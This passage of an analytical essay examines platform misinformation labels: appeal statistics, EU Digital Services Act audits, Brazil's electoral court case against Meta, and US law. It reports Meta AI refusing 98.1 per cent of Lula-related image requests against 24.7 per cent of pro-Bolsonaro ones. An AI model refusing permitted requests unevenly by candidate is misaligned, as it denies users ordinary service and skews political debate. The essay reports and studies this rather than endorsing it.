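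Platforms often don't act on the rulings. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three organisations that monitor hate speech, and knew of only "a handful" that the platforms had implemented. In one misinformation case, International Media Support reported a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to change a newsreader's words about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

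### Why a 30 per cent reversal rate is not a 30 per cent error rate

Platforms reverse far more decisions through their own complaint systems. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions and that platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, restoring many people's posts or accounts. The error rate across all moderation decisions could differ from 30 per cent, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

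Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly labelled posters who appeal, and *c* the share of correctly labelled posters who appeal. If the reviewers make no mistakes:

reversal rate = *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*]

The table applies this to three imaginary platforms, each with 10,000 labels.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 500 (5%) | 3,000 (30%) | 6,000 (60%) |
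| Wrongly labelled posters who appeal | 40 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 30 (0.5%) |
| Correctly labelled posters who appeal | 95 (1%) | 70 (1%) | 70 (1.75%) |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only on platform B, where people with wrong labels are as likely to appeal as everyone else. Platform A is probably more typical, since someone who knows a photograph is genuine has a better reason to appeal. Platform C is also possible, if spammers appeal routinely while ordinary users give up.

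The reversal rate can also change even if the labels stay the same. If platform A simplified its appeal form and twice as many people whose posts were correctly labelled appealed, its rate would fall to 17 per cent. A platform that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero. Instagram lifts a label when the poster fixes the mistake, and if a platform counted these cases as reversals, its rate would include labels that were right.

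Most decisions are never appealed. Platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons in one six-month period, according to the European Commission. At that pace over two years, the 165 million appeals would amount to about 1 per cent of decisions, and appeals would not have tested the accuracy of the rest. The comparison is rough because the database includes online marketplaces and the period may not have been typical.

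People are more likely to appeal if they have staff, lawyers or an income to protect. Owens had lawyers, and organisations that monitor hate speech sent hundreds of disputes to Appeals Centre Europe. Someone with 80 followers may not open the notice, understand it, or think an old post is worth the time. A person whose post Meta demoted without a notice has nothing to appeal against. So a low number of appeals in one language or region might mean that the labels there are good, or that people can't use the form.

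Appeals also uncover few of the false posts that a system failed to label, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain. Other users can report these posts, but a platform that receives no reports will look accurate even if it misses nearly all of them.

### What a platform could learn from reversals

Reversals are much more useful for finding the cause of an error than for estimating how common errors are. Suppose Meta's software matches 4,000 posts to the fact-check of the AI flood picture. Fifty people appeal, and Meta finds that 40 of them posted real photographs. Meta then has good reason to suspend all 4,000 matches and check the ones nobody appealed, but it shouldn't conclude that 80 per cent of the 4,000 are wrong. After that check, Marta should get her label removed even if she never appealed.

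To fix the cause of a wrong label, a platform would have to record why it reversed each decision. If the software matched a post to the wrong fact-check, the platform needs to check every other post matched to that fact-check, and perhaps set a stricter threshold for matches. If the rating was wrong, the fact-checker needs to revise it, which should remove the label from every copy at once. If the poster corrected the content, the label worked as intended and the software needs no change.

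A platform could also estimate its overall error rate by giving the same reviewers a random sample of labels that nobody appealed, mixed in with the appeals so that the reviewers can't tell which is which. Suppose posters appeal 1 per cent of labels and 30 per cent of those turn out to be wrong, while 4 per cent of the unappealed ones are wrong. The overall error rate is then about 4.3 per cent, and posters leave about 13 wrong labels unappealed for every one they appeal.

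## Auditors, regulators and courts

A platform could already mix unappealed labels into its reviewers' work and publish the resulting error rate, but it has little reason to publish a high one. Outsiders usually need someone with the legal power to make the company show them how its labelling system works, including which posts it examined but did not label. In the EU, the European Commission has that power, and hired auditors and approved researchers have weaker versions of it. A Brazilian court used its own powers over Meta during a presidential election in October 2026. In the United States, hardly anyone can force a platform to explain a label.

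### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 40 of the DSA, the Commission can order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Such an order could cover how similar two photographs must be for Meta's software to treat them as the same, a threshold Meta did not disclose after the Lavra labels. The Commission can also inspect a company's offices and demand access to its databases.

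A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta reported revenue of $201 billion last year, according to Wallace, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion.

The Commission has used these powers slowly. By the end of 2025 it had sent 58 formal requests for information, which led to 15 investigations, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Three had finished, two with binding promises from the company and one with a fine. The fine was €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025 over its paid blue ticks, advertisement archive and treatment of researchers. The decision did not settle whether Community Notes are an adequate answer to false posts, which the Commission had begun investigating two years earlier.

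Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess for themselves each year how their services could damage elections, public health, freedom of expression and other interests, and to reduce the risks they find. A labelling system can create such risks by missing falsehoods that mislead voters or by restricting speech with labels on true posts. Platforms must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. Meta would probably have to write such an assessment before replacing its European fact-checkers with community notes.

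The Commission and national regulators summarise the risks in a yearly report. The second appeared in July 2026, and in its commentary *Elections, health, scams* (2026), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) complains that the report doesn't name any measure as good practice. The regulators also warn there that mentioning a measure doesn't mean that it works or that anyone applies it, and the accounts of these measures still come from the platforms themselves. The network has an interest here, because Meta has sharply cut what it pays fact-checkers. But its complaint seems fair; after two rounds of assessments, the report still doesn't show whether the regulators think fact-check labels work better than notes.

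### The yearly audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each of the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the platform chooses the auditor. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor may still have an incentive to be lenient, because the platform can hire another firm for the next audit.

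The audit firm KPMG compared the 23 reports that platforms and search engines had published by December 2025. Auditors gave 19 of the services a negative overall opinion, including TikTok and YouTube. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram declined to give an overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. X's auditor faced the same situation but gave a negative opinion, even though X had no negative result on any single obligation.

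Auditors who feared losing clients would presumably have given more favourable overall opinions. But the overall opinions look harsher than the detailed ones because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the whole opinion negative. On individual obligations, 79 per cent of the opinions were positive, 15 per cent positive with comments and 6 per cent negative. The table shows the results for the duties that matter most to someone whose content has been wrongly labelled.

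| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules diligently and fairly (14.4) | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Publish figures on moderation, including automation (15.1) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Give users reasons for a restriction (17.1) | 62% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Tell users the outcome of a complaint promptly (20.5) | 57% | 19% | 24% | 0% |
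| Keep staff in charge of complaint decisions (20.6) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Report moderators and accuracy by language (42.2) | 43% | 33% | 14% | 10% |

Most of the criticism concerned paperwork and deadlines. Notices arrived late or didn't disclose that software had made the decision. Some transparency reports lacked accuracy figures for automated tools, and others didn't match the company's source data. KPMG's account of the moderation duties does not cover whether labelled claims were false.

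The duty to enforce rules diligently comes closest to requiring that restrictions be correct. KPMG reports that auditors found every platform had met this duty, mostly by relying on processes and controls they had examined under other articles. That finding may reveal little about whether a particular label was correct. Instagram mislabelled a flood photograph posted by Marta, the shopkeeper in Vilnius. If it sent her a complete notice on time and a supervised employee answered her complaint, an auditor could find everything in order while the wrong label stayed on her post.

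Auditors can test controls, by checking that a company has a procedure and follows it, or do substantive testing, by examining the results directly. A substantive test of labels would involve drawing a sample of posts and judging whether each one is false. Article 37 of the DSA doesn't forbid this, but the auditor's job is to check compliance with the DSA, which doesn't require labels to be true.

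Misinformation comes up mainly in the audits of risk assessments, which are also the hardest audits to conclude. Auditors struggled with the broad and subjective terms of Articles 34 and 35. They gave no conclusion for several social media platforms because the Commission was already investigating them. This is awkward because the public has the most reason to want risks examined at platforms under investigation.

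The figures are also a poor basis for ranking companies. Stripchat, an adult webcam site, was the only service with an entirely positive report, and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative results. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so a few failures may have produced many negative results.

### What researchers can ask for

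Researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40 can also apply for a platform's data through the national regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. If the regulator approves the project, the platform must provide the data, including data the public can't see. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A team could in principle request a sample of unlabelled posts and the scores that Meta's classifier gave them, which every outside estimate of recall has lacked. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if providing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

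A separate provision covers researchers' access to data that is already public, such as posts and visible notes. KPMG found no negative opinions on this access in any of the 23 reports, though it notes that auditors did little testing. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were both making access to public data too burdensome, and two months later it fined X partly for obstructing researchers. Some auditors may have left these points aside because investigations were open, but anyone relying on the audits alone would have seen little sign of a problem.

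### The Brazilian election case

Audits take a year and the Commission's investigations take longer. The second round of Brazil's presidential election came three weeks after the first, so the dispute over Meta went to court. The case concerned restrictions on posts and accounts and the behaviour of Meta's AI tools, not labels calling posts false, but it is relevant here because a court tried to make a platform explain an automated system within days.

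Senator Flávio Bolsonaro led President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 47 per cent to 45 in the first round on 4 October. Lula's campaign then accused Meta of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour Bolsonaro. Wallace dates the complaint to 10 October, but *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) dates it to 15 October. The Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the two candidates equally and threatened a fine of 500,000 reais a day. A majority of the justices backed the order the next day, according to *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta* (Morales, 2026).

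The campaign's evidence included limits on sharing some of Lula's posts and a mistranslation by Meta's software. A user had written "Flávio futuro presidiário", meaning that Flávio would end up in prison, and the software translated it into English as "Flávio future president". The campaign also complained that Meta had failed to label some AI-made content, according to Lourenço (2026) in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*.

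Savarese (2026) reported in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* that Meta denied any bias and blamed technical faults, including one that froze view counts on Instagram Reels in more than 100 countries and another that disrupted a tool for making advertisements for a day. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo found internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not.

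A list of errors compiled by one campaign can't settle such a dispute, because the campaign will collect errors that hurt its own candidate. Bolsonaro's side later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. A random sample of both candidates' posts would have been much better evidence, but only Meta could have drawn one that included restricted posts.

On 19 October the court found Meta's first answer inadequate and gave it 24 hours to show that its algorithms and AI treated the candidates equally. If it failed, the daily fine would double to one million reais, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court it treats* (2026). Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including a promise that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The electoral prosecutor's office told the court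 that the reply was still inadequate, partly because Meta had not explained how its AI tool handled content about each candidate.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, for three days at the lower rate and six at the higher one. Macia (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* that Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own, filed some reports in English and given generic answers. Hughes (2026) reports in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders* that the court had so far found no evidence that Meta had tried to influence the result. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze wrote that such a finding would need strong proof of intent, presented in separate proceedings. The court also refused to raise the fine to 10 million reais.

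According to Meta's own filing, its assistant, Meta AI, had refused 24.7 per cent of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1 per cent of requests related to Lula. Macia describes the two groups of requests in slightly different terms, so they may not be comparable. Lula's supporters may also have asked for more images that broke Meta's rules, or a filter may have blocked Lula's name because he was the sitting president, without anyone thinking about the election. Even so, ordinary differences in requests seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

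Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the gap but said the company had not proved that the two candidates now got the same treatment. The court had received what Bellizze called "generic statements of equal treatment". A court-appointed expert could have tested whether the treatment was equal in an afternoon by sending the tool 200 pairs of requests, each pair identical except for the candidate's name.

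The fine was probably too small to affect Meta much. It was worth about $1.46 million by Lourenço's conversion, or 1.44 per cent of what Brazilian campaigns declared spending with Meta in 2026. At last year's rate, Meta earns that much revenue in about four minutes. The order's main achievement was probably obtaining the refusal figures, which nobody outside Meta could have calculated. Lula's coalition can now read most of Meta's filings, but the court kept the technical details of the AI filters secret to protect Meta's business, so other researchers can't check what caused the gap.

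Two further proceedings were under way by mid-November. Federal prosecutors had filed a civil suit against Meta on 21 October over blocked and restricted accounts, and the Federal Police were investigating suspected foreign interference, including possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms.

### Automated oversight in an election

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, examined platforms' preparations for the American midterm elections in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026). In an October report quoted by Wallace, the institute says that platforms increasingly rely on "crowdsourced and automated systems" and have disclosed little about how they test them. It calls relying mainly on such systems for oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

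"Untested" is a fair description, but it doesn't mean "failed". Researchers have studied Community Notes extensively, but mostly over months, and a note that takes seven hours to appear is much less useful the day before a vote. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the bridging formula holds back notes on polarising content, which is more worrying in an election because many of the important falsehoods are polarising. A platform could test its system beforehand by replaying the last week of an earlier campaign and publishing how many known hoaxes it would have caught by polling day.

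In the American cases, nobody had to explain the decisions. When Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account on 17 October, its spokesperson Andy Stone blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he wrote that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool, Anthropic's Claude, reading profiles and posts. Both statements may have been sincere, but the organisers had no equivalent of the Brazilian order to help them find out which was right.

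### Platforms' rights in the United States

American law makes such orders difficult because it treats moderation as speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, and the Texas law forbade them to discriminate by viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws might cover. The majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive, much like editing a newspaper, and that a state can't interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

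A label has an even stronger claim to this protection than a feed does, because it consists of words that the platform adds. A law that required Meta to call a particular post false, or forbade it to, would therefore almost certainly fail. Protection for an AI system's verdicts is less certain. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands moderation to an AI tool and the tool decides what counts as hateful. If it does not, labels that a language model produces alone might get less protection than a fact-checker's, though no majority has adopted that view.

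People who have sued over individual labels have usually lost. Candace Owens sued Lead Stories and USA Today over fact-checks that had led to warnings on her Facebook posts, and the Delaware courts dismissed her case. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, argued that Meta had restricted and labelled its posts on the government's behalf. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2024 because Meta was applying its own policy.

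Even disclosure rules can fail in court. California required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that this probably violated X's rights because it forced the company to take positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed to stop enforcing those parts of the law. American courts might also reject much of what the DSA requires in Europe, although a requirement to publish only error counts would be easier to defend than one to define "disinformation".

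### Government pressure on platforms and on fact-checkers

The Constitution also limits how officials can informally pressure a platform. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an official can't threaten companies to make them punish somebody else's speech. It is hard to prove that a threat caused a particular restriction.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that Biden administration officials had pressured platforms into restricting posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Causation was hard to show because platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the contact with officials, and had continued to use their own judgement. The Court did not decide whether the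 officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them, so the ruling doesn't show that the officials behaved properly.

AI will probably make the cause of a label even harder to trace. If an official persuades a company to add a topic to its policy and the company retrains a classifier on the new policy, the classifier may label a million posts that no official mentioned. A user whose post was labeled would have to connect the label to the official's conversation with the company through a training run she can't inspect.

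President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day signed an order against federal involvement in censorship. On its face, the order gave the *Murthy* plaintiffs much of what they wanted. Since then the administration has also acted against people who study or rate false information:

- In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.
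- In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.
- In December 2025 the State Department told visa officers to look for applicants who had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. Later that month it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and the heads of organisations that study disinformation and online hate.
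- In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its ratings of news sites.

These actions differ in seriousness. A government has some freedom to decide which research it funds, though cancelling grants because of their presumed politics is hard to reconcile with opposing censorship. Demanding a critic's internal documents or refusing someone entry uses state power against speech more directly. The visa bans could also weaken oversight in Europe, since researchers may hesitate to request data under Article 40 if doing so could get them barred from the United States.

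### The case for public oversight of labels

1. A "false" label makes people believe a post less and often reduces its reach.
2. A few companies apply such labels to the speech of a large part of the public, including candidates for office.
3. These companies and their owners have interests in some of the disputed claims.
4. Outsiders can't tell whether those interests influence the labels.
5. Power over public debate that outsiders can't check should answer to a public authority.
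6. So a public authority should oversee the labels.

The evidence for the first premise is good, and nobody seriously disputes the second. The instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump supports the third. The fourth is true of Meta AI's refusals and Meta's demotions, but much less true of Community Notes on X, where the notes, ratings and code are public.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Newspapers also have power and owners with interests, and democracies don't appoint an authority to review their front pages. A supporter of oversight can answer that a newspaper's choices are printed for everyone to see, whereas nobody sees the posts that a platform demoted. This is a good reason to make the platform's choices visible, but not yet a reason to give an authority the power to change them.

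### The case against a government judge of truth

Opponents of giving governments power over labels argue that they shouldn't have it at all, even if they would usually use it correctly, because whoever can order labels on and off decides which claims the public sees marked as false. Governments are parties to many of the disputes. Ukraine and Russia each had an official account of what hit the Lavra cathedral, and a ministry in either country with power over labels would obviously have been tempted to use it. Even a government that resists the temptation leaves the power to its successors. A state's mistake could also spread to every platform at once, whereas X is free to disagree when Meta makes one.

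The premise about temptation is well supported. American officials of both parties have accused the other side of misusing its influence over platforms, each with some evidence. The premise about errors spreading is also plausible. If a government had made every platform treat a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as false in early 2021, they would all have treated an open question as settled.

States already judge truth in some settings. Courts decide whether a newspaper libelled someone, whether a company lied to investors and whether a witness committed perjury. They hear individual cases, with evidence from both sides, a public judgment and an appeal, and the government of the day can't normally choose the outcome. A public authority can also correct a claim about the date of an election much more safely than a claim about who won a debate. The argument against state oversight of labels is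 therefore strong when a ministry supervises them continuously, but weaker when an independent court hears a complaint about one of them.

### Disclosure, testing and appeal without verdicts

Both arguments are compatible with a middle position, in which the state may require platforms to disclose how their labels work, test them and hear appeals, but may not dictate how they label any particular post. Under this position, a regulator could fine Meta for refusing to publish an error rate for its image matching, but couldn't order Meta to remove a label from a post because the regulator thought the post was true.

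Much of the DSA doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about vaccines or wars, including the duties to give reasons, publish accuracy figures, hear complaints and give researchers access to data. The duty to reduce systemic risks depends more on such opinions, because the Commission must form some view of which posts are harmful before it can decide that a platform has done too little about harm to "civic discourse". The Commission is a political body that both investigates companies and fines them.

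The Brazilian case contains both kinds of order. The justices fined Meta for late and incomplete answers, which the middle position allows. Their first order, to treat two candidates equally, went further, and its effect depends on what "equally" means. If it meant equal refusal rates, and one candidate's supporters asked for more images that break Meta's rules, the company would have to refuse acceptable requests or allow forbidden ones. Similarly, a regulator who demanded equal numbers of "false" labels for each party would be dictating verdicts, even without naming specific posts.

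A more troubling objection is that demands for disclosure can themselves be a form of pressure. The FTC asked Media Matters for documents but never told it what to publish. Answering such a demand costs money and exposes sources, and other groups see what criticism may bring. A platform facing a fine of one million reais a day might reasonably decide to stop restricting anything about the candidate who complained, including posts that break its rules. Officials can change verdicts this way even if they only ask for information.

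The objection is a good reason to control how officials ask for figures. The FTC's demand went to one organisation after it had annoyed powerful people. A general law that requires every platform above a certain size to report each year is much harder to use as a punishment, because officials can't choose the target or the timing. It also helps if companies are penalised only for withholding figures, whatever the results, if the figures go to the public as well as to a minister, and if a company can challenge a demand in court before paying a penalty.

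Those conditions won't remove the pressure completely. A platform that has to publish its wrong labels by party will know how each party is likely to react, and may adjust its labels to avoid a dispute. But it already adjusts to disputes it can predict, and without published figures nobody else can see it. A court can't wait for a yearly report during an election, but it could limit the pressure by having an independent expert run the paired requests and publish the results for both candidates, while keeping the filter's code sealed.
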